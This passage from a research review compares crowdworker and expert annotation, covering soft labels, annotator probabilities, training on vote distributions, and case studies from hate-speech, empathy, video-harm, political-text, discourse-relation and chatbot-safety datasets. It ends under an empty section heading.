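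Smoothing can also make two groups look more alike than they are. In the antidepressant example, setting α to 1 changes the two groups' shares to 7/12 and 6/7, which reduces the distance from 0.40 to 0.27 although the votes are the same. Researchers comparing a crowd with a panel should therefore use the raw votes and account for small samples in the statistical test.

Even without smoothing, a soft label of 0.60 doesn't show how many people voted. If every share was equally likely beforehand, there is a 95% probability that the group's true share is between 22% and 88% after a 3–2 split, and between about 50% and 69% after a 60–40 split. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) represents this uncertainty with a probability distribution over the possible shares, known as a Dirichlet distribution, instead of a single set of shares. The distribution also accounts for each worker's reliability and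 uncertainty, and a model then learns to predict it.

### Asking each worker for probabilities

A vote also hides how sure the worker was. If all five workers think a post is slightly more likely to be hateful than not, the vote will be 5–0. To capture this uncertainty, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, asked workers for probabilities. They recruited 248 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform for finding research participants, and showed them images from the same set as CIFAR-10H, mostly ones that earlier workers had disagreed on.

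Each worker named the label they thought most probable and gave it a probability. They could do the same for a second label, and they ruled out any labels that definitely didn't apply. If someone put "truck" at 70% and "automobile" at 20%, the researchers spread the remaining 10% over the labels the worker hadn't ruled out. The researchers then averaged the workers' probabilities for each image to get its soft label.

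Probabilities from about six workers per image were enough to train models that performed about as well as models trained on the 51 votes per image in CIFAR-10H. But the median time to give probabilities was 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a vote, so six workers spent about 192 seconds on each image, while 51 voters spent about 92. The estimate for the votes leaves out the training those workers received, but Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the extra time is a serious limitation.

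The method makes more sense when recruiting more annotators is harder than getting more time from each one. Collins and colleagues suggest medicine and criminal justice as examples, and a panel of three psychiatrists would be an obvious group to try it with. However, they tested it only with crowdworkers sorting images into ten categories, and they warn that people may mean different things by "50%".

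An average of probabilities also differs from a label distribution. Suppose three workers would label a post "hateful" and put the probability that it is at 95%, 90% and 85%, while two would vote against the label and put the probability at 45% and 40%. The average is 71%, although only 60% of the workers would choose the label. Averaging also gives 60% both when five people are each 60% sure that the post is hateful and when three are certain it is and two are certain it isn't, so a project should keep the individual answers.

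Collins and colleagues also asked participants to consider how 100 other crowdworkers might respond. This may have made their answers more representative, but the probabilities could be partly forecasts of other people's labels. For a question such as "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", a researcher would need to ask workers separately for their own view and their forecast of others' answers.

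### What models learn from soft labels

Most research on soft labels tests them as training data. Researchers train a model on labelled items, have it predict a distribution for new ones, and measure how close its predictions are to people's labels.

Models that learn from distributions usually reproduce distributions better than models that learn from majority labels. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty*, trained otherwise identical models both ways on three datasets. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' predictions and the votes on new items:

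| Dataset | Average votes per item | Divergence, majority labels | Divergence, vote shares | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous images from CIFAR-10H | 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 | 32% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 13% |
| Politeness of a text | 6.7 | 0.430 | 0.361 | 16% |

The reduction averaged about 20% across the three tasks. Singh and colleagues report an average of 32%, but that is the figure for the images alone. On politeness, the most subjective task, the reduction was 16%, and accuracy at predicting the majority label stayed at 52%.

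Some improvement was to be expected. Training on vote shares minimises cross-entropy, which equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence plus a constant that depends only on the votes. Only one set of models was therefore trained to do well on the measure that the researchers used for evaluation. The models also remained poor at identifying which items divide people. The correlation between a model's uncertainty and the workers' disagreement rose on every dataset, but only to between 0.28 and 0.49.

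Singh and colleagues argue that when an item is truly ambiguous, the distribution of votes is the ground truth. This is a good reason not to force a single answer on such items. But recorded votes also include errors, and fewer than seven votes per text give only a rough estimate of a group's views on politeness.

There is less evidence on which kind of soft label works best. Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Aggregating soft labels from crowd annotations improves uncertainty estimation under distribution shift*, compared eight methods on four language and vision tasks, testing the models on data that differed from their training data. They recommend averaging the soft labels from different methods. In most settings, this improved the models' uncertainty estimates while raw performance stayed consistent. The benefit was clearest with highly subjective labels and a moderate amount of training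 data. The choice of method mattered less with very little or abundant data.

Averaging the vote share, the softmax and the Dawid–Skene posterior is a reasonable hedge for training a model, but it doesn't produce a better estimate of a group's opinion. For the post with three votes to two, the average is 0.71. With 60 votes to 40, it is 0.87. More votes at the same ratio don't bring the average closer to the vote share of 0.60, because the softmax and the posterior both approach 1.

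An earlier version of the study, Wright and Augenstein's *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization* (2022), shows how much the ranking of methods depends on the test. In its toxic comment detection task, models trained on Dawid–Skene and MACE labels clearly outperformed those trained on vote shares or softmax labels. But the test had only one gold label per comment, so a model scored well by predicting that label with suitable confidence, whether or not it also predicted how people's opinions divided. Such a test favours methods that estimate one true label, as Dawid–Skene and MACE do.

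### Predicting people one at a time

A developer can also build a soft label by predicting each person's label and adding up the predictions. In 2025, the third Learning with Disagreements competition tested how well systems predicted both the distribution of labels and each annotator's label. Its four datasets covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and the sentence pairs that Weber-Genzel and colleagues had used to separate errors from real variation (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). Fifteen teams submitted predictions, and the top three overall all built their soft labels from predictions of individual labels.

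The irony data consisted of online replies in nine languages. About five crowdworkers marked each reply as ironic or not. The organisers scored predictions by Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation distance. Halving their figures gives a total variation distance of 0.21 for the best system, 0.26 for always predicting the most frequent distribution and 0.34 for random predictions. For sarcasm, which people rated from 1 to 6, the organisers used Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted votes would have to move along the scale to match the actual distribution. The best system was off by 0.75 points on average, compared with 1.17 for always predicting the most frequent distribution.

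A distance of 0.21 is better than it looks, because if the true share is 60%, the share among five random workers will differ from it by about 0.17 on average through sampling alone. A system that knows who the five workers are can do better by predicting each one's label, which may help explain why predicting individuals worked so well. The winning team also reported large gains from showing its model examples of each annotator's past labels, while demographic details made almost no difference.

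Predicting the votes of five known people is the wrong goal for a developer who wants to know what a wider population thinks. Everyone whose labels appeared in the competition's test data had also contributed to the training data, so, as Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge, the competition didn't measure how well systems predict the labels of people absent from the training data. It also didn't test whether a system trained on crowdworkers' labels could predict those of an expert panel.

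### Close to the crowd or close to the experts

None of these training studies compared a model's predictions with the label distribution of an expert panel, and a model can move closer to the crowd while moving further from experts. Suppose 60% of workers and 90% of experts would call a chatbot's reply unsafe. A soft-label model that learns the workers' distribution perfectly predicts 60%, which matches the crowd but is 30 percentage points from the experts. A model that learns only the workers' majority label predicts 100%, which is 40 points from the crowd but only 10 from the experts.

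Uma and colleagues' results show a similar conflict in real data. They measured each model's accuracy against gold labels and its cross-entropy against the crowd's distribution, where lower is closer:

| Training labels | Tweets: accuracy on gold labels | Tweets: cross-entropy to crowd | Street and landscape photos: accuracy on gold labels | Street and landscape photos: cross-entropy to crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
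| Gold | 89.2% | 3.34 | 97.2% | 4.86 |
| Crowd's majority | 77.9% | 2.58 | 80.4% | 3.07 |
| Crowd's soft labels | 80.0% | 1.67 | 84.9% | 1.64 |

Models trained on gold labels agreed best with the gold labels and were furthest from the crowd's distribution. Their overconfidence can't fully explain that distance, because models trained on the crowd's majority label also learned from a single answer per item and came closer to the crowd. Models trained on soft labels came closer than the majority-trained models to both the gold labels and the crowd's distribution, but their accuracy on the gold labels was still 9 to 12 points below that of the gold-trained models.

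These tasks mostly have right answers, and each item had only one gold label, so the results don't show how far the models were from a distribution of expert opinion. Measuring that would require several experts to label the same items as the crowd, as well as the crowd's original votes, which researchers generally can't recover from a softmax or a posterior. This is a good reason to follow Lefort and colleagues' advice to publish workers' anonymous answers along with the method used to combine them.

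## How closely do crowds match experts on texts and videos?

Most studies that compare crowds with experts have several workers per item but only one expert answer, so they can test whether the crowd's overall answer matches the expert's, but not whether the crowd's answers vary as experts' answers would. Agreement on the overall answer varies widely between studies. One crowd's majority matched an expert on 88% of comments, while another crowd's labels were almost unrelated to the experts'.

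Early results encouraged researchers to rely on crowds. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2008 study by Snow and co-authors as showing that ten crowd labels per item give satisfactory accuracy on various linguistic tasks. Accuracy is measured against a reference answer, so this finding was also about verdicts rather than label distributions.

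### An expert who agreed with the crowd

One of the closest matches comes from German comments on TikTok. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) looked for hostility towards immigrants in comments on six political parties' accounts. They recruited eight German speakers through Prolific and kept six after a qualification test of 50 comments. All six labelled the same 250 comments, including the 50 from the test, and three workers labelled each of another 950. An independent expert then labelled 120 of these 1,200 comments without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.73). Because the sample was small, the 95% interval for the agreement runs from about 81% to 93%.

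The expert and the majority of workers differed on 14 comments. When the workers were unanimous, the expert agreed with them 96.3% of the time, so the workers must have been divided on at least ten of the 14.

One expert can't supply a distribution, but the kappas hint at how a panel of experts might have labeled the comments. The expert's average kappa with individual workers was 0.65, while the workers' average kappa with one another was 0.47. Hakimi and colleagues argue that this justifies combining the workers' answers into a majority label. If everyone's labels reflect a shared view plus independent noise, the two figures imply that the expert's labels contained very little noise, and that two such experts would agree at a kappa of about 0.65²/0.47, or 0.90. A panel of them would be nearly unanimous on most comments, and the crowd's splits would greatly overstate the experts' disagreement.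 This is only a rough calculation from one expert and 120 comments.

The task format probably helped. In an early pilot, workers answered a single question that combined a comment's subject, target and tone, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.175. Hakimi and colleagues then split the judgement in two. Workers first said whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes. Krippendorff's alpha on the final label was 0.49 for the 200 comments in the next pilot and 0.43 for the 950 in the main round. This wasn't a controlled experiment, so the format may not explain all of the improvement. Workers agreed more on what a comment was about (alpha of 0.57 to 0.59) than on whether it was negative (0.43 to 0.49).

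### Crowds give higher marks for empathy

Crowds and experts differed far more over empathy. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) took 50 conversations from each of four datasets, all between a person describing a problem and another offering support. Crowdworkers had already answered three to nine questions about each conversation, depending on the dataset, on scales of three, five or seven points. Three co-authors with expertise in communication then answered the same questions independently. For each of the 21 questions, Kumar and colleagues compared the experts' median rating with the crowd's mean rating. The crowd ranged from one to eleven workers per conversation.

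The study measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. On a five-point scale, a one-point difference gets a penalty of 1 and a four-point difference gets a penalty of 16. The median kappa across the 21 questions was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but its results table supports 0.33. The crowd's average rating was higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 questions.

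Weighted kappa, like the psychiatrists' alpha, falls when one group rates more generously than the other. If two groups' ratings correlate at 0.6 and each have a standard deviation of one point, kappa is about 0.6 when their averages are equal and 0.4 when one group's average is a point higher. The crowd's low kappas therefore reflect some mixture of differences in generosity and differences in ranking.

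The median also hides large differences between questions:

| What raters judged about the reply | Experts with each other | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it expressed warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Whether it was on topic | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Whether it was easy to understand | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Whether it communicated an understanding of the person's experience | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| How much practical advice it gave | 0.77 | 0.34 |
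| Whether it would make the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Whether it understood the person's feelings | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Whether it dismissed the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.12 |

On the first four questions, the crowd matched the experts' median more closely than a typical pair of experts matched each other. These questions are exceptions to Kumar and colleagues' statement that the crowd's agreement with the experts was consistently lower than the experts' agreement with each other. The comparison slightly favours the crowd, because a median of three ratings is less noisy than one expert's rating.

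Crowdworkers and experts sometimes interpreted the same reply in opposite ways. The experts thought the reply "Yea, we all wish things were different" dismissed a worried person's emotions by treating the problem as something everyone has. One crowdworker thought it validated the emotions, another that it encouraged the person to say more, a third that it demonstrated understanding, and a fourth that it was dismissive. In 48% of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the reply was validating or understanding, while no two experts ever disagreed in that way.

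The EPITOME dataset, which consists of replies to posts in mental health forums on Reddit, allows a rough comparison of distributions. Workers saw strong signs of understanding in 50% of conversations and experts in 20%, so the total variation distance between the groups' pooled ratings was at least 0.30. The average distance on individual conversations must have been at least as large.

However, the experts may not have been the right standard. For one dataset, the people who had described their problems also rated how the replies made them feel. On six of the nine questions, the crowd agreed with these support seekers more closely than the experts did, with a median weighted kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowd and the support seekers may both have inflated their ratings out of politeness. That could explain the agreement, but if the question is whether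 a reply would make someone feel understood, there is a strong case for using that person's own answer as the standard.

### Similar totals from different videos

The worst match came from a study that appeared to screen its workers carefully. In *MetaHarm*, Jo and Wojcieszak (2025) asked 544 Mechanical Turk workers to classify 19,422 YouTube videos as harmful or harmless. All the workers had the platform's "master" status and an approval rate above 95%. Applicants also had to pass five filter questions, which 93.89% did. Three workers labelled each video, and the majority label became the crowd's answer.

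Agreement among the workers was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21. Jo and Wojcieszak used the majority label for each video, hoping to cancel some of the individual variation, but these labels barely tracked the experts' labels. Their area under the curve (AUC) was 0.52, while random guessing would give 0.50. AUC here is the probability that a video the experts called harmful scores higher than one they called harmless, with ties counting as half.

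The totals looked much closer than the labels on individual videos. Excluding unavailable and undecided videos, the experts called 82% of videos harmful and the crowd 74%, so the pooled distributions were eight points apart. But if the AUC reflects the crowd's majority labels, the crowd labelled as harmful about 75% of the videos the experts called harmful and about 71% of those they called harmless. The two groups would still agree on two-thirds of videos because both used "harmful" so often. Their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) would be about 0.03.

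The experts were ten trained students of communication and digital media, and most videos were labelled by only one of them. Still, unreliable expert labels can't explain the whole failure. On the 11.4% of videos that several students labelled, they agreed 88% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.59 if they called 82% of those videos harmful. GPT-4-Turbo, given the written categories and the videos' text and still images, reached an AUC of 0.70.

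Workers may have had a different idea of harm from the students, who learned to classify ordinary video game footage as an addictive harm and an exaggerated title as a clickbait harm. An untrained viewer might reasonably consider both harmless. But workers who shared an everyday standard of harm would have agreed with one another more, so many were probably confused by the categories or hurried. The median worker took 18 minutes to classify 25 videos, or 44 seconds per video. Filter questions that 94% of people pass can't remove many careless workers.

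### Clear texts and disputed texts

Political texts provide a better test of whether crowds divide as experts do. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) recreated classification tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a passage treats climate change as a security threat. They recruited 165 crowdworkers in the United States through CloudResearch Connect. The workers had to be native English speakers, have an approval rate of at least 95%, pass attention and bot checks, and finish within 48 minutes. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to discourage chatbot use. Each worker read the instructions for one task and classified 20 texts, and every text got labels from at least ten people.

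Nakamura and colleagues, three doctoral students in political science, used their own labels as the main reference. The average alpha between a worker and one of these coders was 0.20, compared with 0.33 between a language model and a coder. Agreement was low partly because, for each task, they picked the ten texts on which language models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. For comparison, the six experts in Benoit and co-authors' 2016 study of crowdsourced political data had an average alpha of 0.45 on the 100 texts that Nakamura and colleagues checked.

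For two of the 14 tasks, Nakamura and colleagues also recruited five political scientists who specialise in the subjects concerned, two for one task and three for the other. They labelled the same texts as the crowd. The table shows how often two people gave the same label, with "clear" and "disputed" defined by agreement among the language models:

| Pair | Clear texts | Disputed texts |
|---|---|---|
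| Two experts | 93% | 60% |
| A worker and an expert | 68% | 66% |
| Two workers | 60% | 66% |

On the disputed texts, workers agreed with experts slightly more often than experts agreed with each other. Workers fell short only on the clear texts, where experts nearly always agreed. A study that tests a crowd only on difficult items can therefore make it look like a reasonable substitute for experts.

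The figures for clear texts also give a rough estimate of each group's spread. If opinion split in the same proportions on every text, 93% agreement between two experts would mean their profession was split about 96 to 4. A worker would match such experts 68% of the time if about 70% of workers gave the experts' usual answer. A majority of 11 independent workers would then give that answer about 92% of the time. But the crowd's distribution would still be 70–30 rather than the experts' 96–4, a total variation distance of 0.26, and recruiting more workers wouldn't reduce it.

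Across all 14 tasks, the crowd disagreed only a little more on texts that divided the three doctoral students than on texts where the students were unanimous. Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement with Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of workers who say yes. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.5 when they split evenly. The average was 0.27 when the students were unanimous and 0.37 when they were split, which are the values for 84–16 and 75–25 splits among workers. The crowd's disagreement therefore gives some information about which texts are ambiguous, but workers also disagree a good deal when a text is clear.

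The expert comparison covers only 40 texts and uses very small panels, so the exact figures are unreliable. But the contrast on clear texts is large enough to take seriously, and it is consistent with the larger comparison with the doctoral students.

### Ten labels for each pair of sentences

Researchers have collected unusually full crowd distributions for discourse relations, the links readers infer between sentences. For example, one sentence might say that rebellious senators assassinated Caesar, and the next that a new series of civil wars broke out. Readers can take the wars as a result of the assassination or just as the next thing the text mentions, and both readings may be right.

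Terms such as "conjunction" mean little to most crowdworkers, so Yung and co-authors devised a way in 2019 to collect the labels indirectly:

1. A worker types a word or phrase that best connects the two sentences, such as "however".
2. Because many connectives are ambiguous, the software offers a list of more specific ones based on what the worker typed. After "however", the list includes "on the contrary", which marks a contrast, and "despite this", which marks a denied expectation. If the software doesn't recognise the typed phrase, it offers a standard list of twelve.
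3. Researchers work out the relation from the two choices.

Workers choose freely in the first step and from a fixed set of options in the second. Pyatkin and colleagues compared this method with another, in which workers turn one sentence into a question that the other answers. For example, a worker who thinks one sentence describes a result of the other might write "What is the result of Caesar being assassinated?" Ten workers used each method on about 1,200 pairs of sentences, and the two methods had separate crowds.

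Workers had to be native English speakers with at least an undergraduate degree, living in the United Kingdom, Ireland, the United States or Canada. They then did a recruitment task with immediate feedback, and those who got at least half the answers right could continue. Scholman and co-authors introduced this procedure in 2022, and Pyatkin and colleagues cite it as a good compromise between quality and cost. The pass mark is low, but with about 30 possible relations, nobody would reach it by guessing.

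Trained annotators had labelled two groups of these sentence pairs. For 300 pairs from Wikipedia, two annotators chose labels and a third verified them, and they gave 47% of the pairs more than one label. For 302 newspaper pairs, the labels came from the Penn Discourse Treebank, a standard research collection that gave only 8% of these pairs more than one label. Pyatkin and colleagues compared these with every label that at least two crowdworkers had chosen:

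| | Wikipedia | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels per pair | 1.54 | 1.08 |
| Connective method: at least one label in common | 85% | 57% |
| Connective method: all labels the same | 11% | 10% |
| Question method: at least one label in common | 89% | 49% |
| Question method: all labels the same | 13% | 7% |

For Wikipedia, the crowds usually chose at least one of the experts' labels, but rarely the same full set. Some overlap is likely by chance when both groups give several labels. A kappa adapted for multiple labels corrects for this, and it was still higher for Wikipedia (0.82 and 0.86 for the two methods) than for the newspaper (0.52 and 0.45).

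Part of the difference may come from how the experts recorded their answers. If a pair supports two readings and the experts record only one, the crowd gets no credit for finding the other. But the newspaper sample also included up to 15 pairs of each type of relation, so rare relations were overrepresented, which probably made the task harder.

Even this study doesn't compare two full distributions, because the expert data list labels without their proportions. Pyatkin and colleagues dropped labels with a single vote, which removed about a quarter of the crowd's votes. Those votes may have been errors or minority readings. To calculate a Jensen–Shannon divergence, the researchers gave equal weight to every remaining label on each side, so a crowd that split 8–2 between "result" and "conjunction" would look the same as one that split 2–8.

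### The question changes the distribution

Pyatkin and colleagues had the original vote shares when they compared the two crowds with each other. The crowds shared at least one label on 88% of sentence pairs but had identical sets of labels on only 6%, a lower rate of full agreement than either crowd had with the experts.

Each method favoured certain relations. The table counts labels that the crowd chose but the experts did not, over both groups of expert-labelled pairs:

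| Relation | Connective method | Question method |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 187 | 110 |
| Denied expectation, with the second sentence denying it | 47 | 15 |
| Contrast | 39 | 84 |
| First sentence gives detail about the second | 13 | 39 |

The wording explains some of these differences. "Despite this" fits naturally into many passages, so workers often chose it over the more awkward phrase that marks a contrast. In speeches from the European Parliament, many workers inserted "considering this", which the connective method records as a result. In those speeches, the connective method labelled 36% of the question method's conjunctions as results. Some workers using the question method reversed the order of events by writing "After what he left the house?" when they probably meant "What did he do after he left the house?"

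Some of these extra labels were plausible readings that the trained annotators had missed, especially with the question method, which makes rare relations easier to express. Each method also had its own crowd, of 199 people for connectives and 43 for questions, so some of the difference may come from the people. But Pyatkin and colleagues think the preference for "result" in parliamentary speeches came from the method, because many workers showed it.

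The distributions also seem to be stable for a given method. Pyatkin and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Scholman and Demberg in which a new group of ten workers almost perfectly replicated the connectives that an earlier group had inserted. But stability is weak evidence that a crowd has captured how readers in general understand a text, because a different question can produce another distribution that may be just as stable.

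Researchers who know a method's bias can correct some of it. Pyatkin and colleagues simulated labelling every pair with the cheaper connective method, then using the question method to relabel the pairs marked as results. This raised the share of pairs with at least one expert label from 85% to 91% on Wikipedia and from 57% to 60% on the newspaper texts.

### What separates close matches from poor ones

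Combining more labels helps only if workers tend to give the expert's answer. If three workers each independently give the expert's answer to a yes-or-no question with probability q, their majority gives it with probability 3q² − 2q³. The majority therefore matches the expert 90% of the time when q is 80%, but only 53% of the time when q is 52%. This fits the results for the TikTok comments, where kappa with the expert rose from 0.65 for individual workers to 0.73 for the majority, and for the YouTube videos, where the majority of three was hardly better than chance. Averaging also can't remove a tendency that workers share, such as rating empathy generously.

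Crowds seem to agree with experts more on familiar categories, though not reliably. In the political tasks, the crowd's alpha with the doctoral students was 0.36 for fiscal policy, 0.34 for finance and 0.32 for taxes, but only 0.05 for advice on the art of rulership and 0.02 for climate change as a security threat. Yet the lowest alpha was −0.15 for gun control, which most Americans know well. Language models did equally badly on gun control, so the instructions or the choice of texts may explain the low agreement. Knowing more about politics didn't clearly help individual workers. Those with more education or who followed the news more closely agreed with the students slightly more often, but the differences were no longer statistically significant once Nakamura and colleagues compared workers on the same task.

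The empathy results suggest a narrower explanation, that crowds do worse when a judgement depends on a theory they haven't learned. The crowd did well at judging whether a reply was on topic or expressed warmth, which ordinary readers can tell from the words. It did badly at judging whether a reply dismissed someone's emotions, for which the experts applied a theory. But it also did badly on practical advice, which is just as visible in the text and on which the experts agreed strongly, so some workers may have read less carefully.

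The length of the rating scale is hard to separate from everything else. The median kappa between crowd and experts was highest in the dataset with the shortest scale:

| Dataset | Scale | Workers per conversation | Median kappa, crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPITOME | 3 points | 1, trained for up to an hour | 0.51 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 5 points | 2 | 0.35 |
| Lend an Ear | 5 points | 2 to 11 | 0.33 |
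| Perceived Empathy | 7 points | 2 to 4 | 0.19 |

Two of these datasets asked similar questions about advice, one on a five-point scale and the other on a seven-point scale. The crowd's kappa was almost the same, at 0.33 and 0.34, so the longer scale did not obviously lower agreement on that question. The differences between datasets may be due more to the questions, the conversations or the workers.

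Training might explain why a single EPITOME worker matched the experts better than the average of several untrained workers did elsewhere. EPITOME's workers received feedback on 100 practice labels. Kumar and colleagues conclude that training doesn't bring workers level with experts, because these workers still fell short when judging whether a reply explored the person's feelings, with a kappa of 0.51 against 0.76 between experts. But that shows only that an hour of training wasn't enough for this question. Measuring the effect of training would require trained and untrained workers to rate the same conversations.

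Nakamura and colleagues tested clearer instructions by randomly assigning workers to an original or a revised set of rules for deciding whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics. The revised rules had more precise definitions and guidance on mixed cases. Ten workers used the original rules and twelve used the revised ones, on the same 20 texts. Alpha among the workers rose from 0.05 to 0.36. Their agreement with the three doctoral students, who had also applied each version, rose from 60% to 66%, but the 95% interval for the change ran from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 17. The revised rules clearly made the workers agree more with one another, but the evidence that they brought the workers closer to the students is weak.

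## How closely do crowds match experts when grading AI outputs for safety?

The most detailed comparison of crowd and expert safety labels uses DICES-350, a set of 350 chatbot conversations. In each one, a person spent up to five turns trying to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe or undesirable reply. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports that 123 people in the United States rated the chatbot's last reply in every conversation. The researchers aimed for equal numbers in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four racial or ethnic groups. After they removed 19 suspected spammers, 104 raters remained, 49 of them from the youngest age band.

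Each rater answered 16 questions with "yes", "no" or "unsure". Eight questions covered harmful content, four covered unfair bias, and two covered company policy on polarising topics and endorsements. Misinformation and political affiliation had one question each. A single "yes" made the rater's overall label "unsafe", so someone who mistakenly answered "yes" to each question 2% of the time would call 28% of harmless replies unsafe.

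The experts provided much less information. An in-house trust and safety expert, who writes rater guidelines and oversees safety evaluations, gave each conversation one gold label and a reason for it. A pool of five other experts then verified the label.

### Where the crowd and the gold labels differ

Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *A Case for Moving Beyond “Gold Data” in AI Safety Evaluation*, compared the gold labels with the majority label of the 104 raters:

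| | Gold label: safe | Gold label: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority: safe | 46% | 30% |
| Crowd majority: unsafe | 4% | 20% |

The crowd's majority label differed from the gold label on 34% of conversations, and the crowd was more lenient in most of those. Only the crowd's majority was "safe" in 30% of conversations, and only the gold label was "safe" in 4%. (One sentence in the paper reverses the labels for the 4%, but the table matches Aroyo and colleagues' account.) Overall, the crowd's majority was "safe" for 76% of conversations and the gold label for 50%, so chance agreement is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.5. Actual agreement was 66%, so kappa is (0.66 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.32.

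When most crowdworkers rated a reply unsafe, the expert's gold label was also "unsafe" 83% of the time. But the crowd majority caught only 40% of the replies with an "unsafe" gold label, so a developer who relied on it to enforce the company's policy would have missed most violations. These rates may not apply to ordinary chatbot use, because every conversation was adversarial and the researchers chose the sample to be about half unsafe.

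Individual raters matched the gold labels less well than their majority vote did. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) reports a cross-kappa of 0.20 between the raters and the gold labels. Given how often each label appears in the two sets, this means a typical rater differed from the gold label on roughly 40% of conversations.

Agreement also depended on the reason for calling a reply unsafe. To calculate correlations, Wang and colleagues averaged the raters' answers for each conversation, counting "unsafe" as 1, "unsure" as 0 and "safe" as −1:

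| Reason | Correlation with gold | Cross-kappa with gold |
|---|---|---|
| Political affiliation | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Harmful content | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Unfair bias | Between 0.39 and 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Misinformation | Between 0.39 and 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Company policy | 0.39 | 0.13 |

The crowd and the experts reported policy violations at similar rates but largely in different conversations, so comparing the totals would have hidden the disagreement, as with the YouTube videos. The experts cited bias more often than the crowd did. Their rate was 24.6% against the crowd's 11.6% for bias about inherited attributes, such as race, and 11.5% against 2.8% for bias about gender or sexuality. The crowd more often cited harmful advice and "bot derogation", where the chatbot goes along with a user's abuse of it.

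By topic, the correlations ranged from about 0.96 for violent or gory conversations to 0.25 for personal insults, with religious and sexist conversations also near the bottom. Many topics had few conversations, and only the correlations for health, race, violence and politics were statistically significant after correcting for testing many topics. The low correlation for religion is especially weak evidence because only two religious conversations had a "safe" gold label. The result for sexist conversations is more informative because the share of raters who called a reply unsafe varied relatively little across them. Wang and colleagues therefore think the crowd consistently disagreed with the experts and wasn't just confused.

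### What one gold label leaves out

None of these figures compares two label distributions, because each conversation has 104 crowd labels but only one expert label. In one conversation, a user asked why Asian people were "so scrawny", and the chatbot replied that it might not be the best one to ask and asked why the user wanted to know. The experts' gold label was "unsafe", for bias, but 70 of the 104 crowd raters called the reply safe. If all trust and safety experts would call it unsafe, the total variation distance between the two groups' label distributions is at least 0.67. If only 60% of them would, it could be as low as 0.27.

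The five verifiers don't solve this problem, because the dataset doesn't record how many of them hesitated, and people who check an existing label may accept one they wouldn't have chosen. If the verifiers had labelled the conversations independently before seeing the first expert's answer, the dataset could have included a small expert distribution for each conversation.

MultiPref, a dataset by Miranda and co-authors, contains 10,461 pairs of AI replies. Two crowdworkers and two experts compared the replies in each pair. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the experts had a graduate degree in the relevant field. The annotators judged which reply was better overall, as well as which was more helpful, truthful and harmless, so the overall verdicts are only partly about safety.

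*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowdworkers with experts on the 2,885 pairs where both crowdworkers agreed with each other and both experts did too. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs, counting a tie as a verdict, and picked opposite winners on 9.2%.

This looks like a real difference between crowdworkers and experts, but sampling could produce much of it. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs. Suppose that on every pair, both professions would split 65% for one verdict, 25% for another and 10% for the third. Two people from the same group would then disagree about half the time, as the experts did. Even when both groups happened to be unanimous, their verdicts would differ about a quarter of the time:

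1 − (0.65⁴ + 0.25⁴ + 0.10⁴) / (0.65² + 0.25² + 0.10²)² ≈ 0.255

Two groups with identical label distributions could therefore produce all of the 23.6% disagreement. The expected rate depends on how opinion varies from pair to pair. It would be 17% if a quarter of the pairs had an obvious answer and opinion on the rest split evenly three ways. Jha also found that two groups of experts can disagree at least as often. On MT-Bench, another collection of AI replies, the benchmark's creators and a group of recruited experts gave different verdicts on 30.5% of the 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous.

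Three language models' judgements of a sample of the MultiPref pairs are better evidence that the crowd and the experts differ. The models agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. If the two groups had the same label distributions, the models should have matched both about equally often. But when Jha included pairs on which a model's answer depended on the order of the replies, the gaps shrank, and two of the three were no longer clearly different from zero.

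Crowd and expert labels produced the same ranking of the six AI models in MultiPref. Jha warns against relying on this, and estimates an 86% chance that switching groups would change the position of at least one model in a ranking of ten. A stable ranking also doesn't help much when a developer uses the labels to train a model or block particular replies, because those uses depend on the label for each item.

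### A crowd with a detailed rubric

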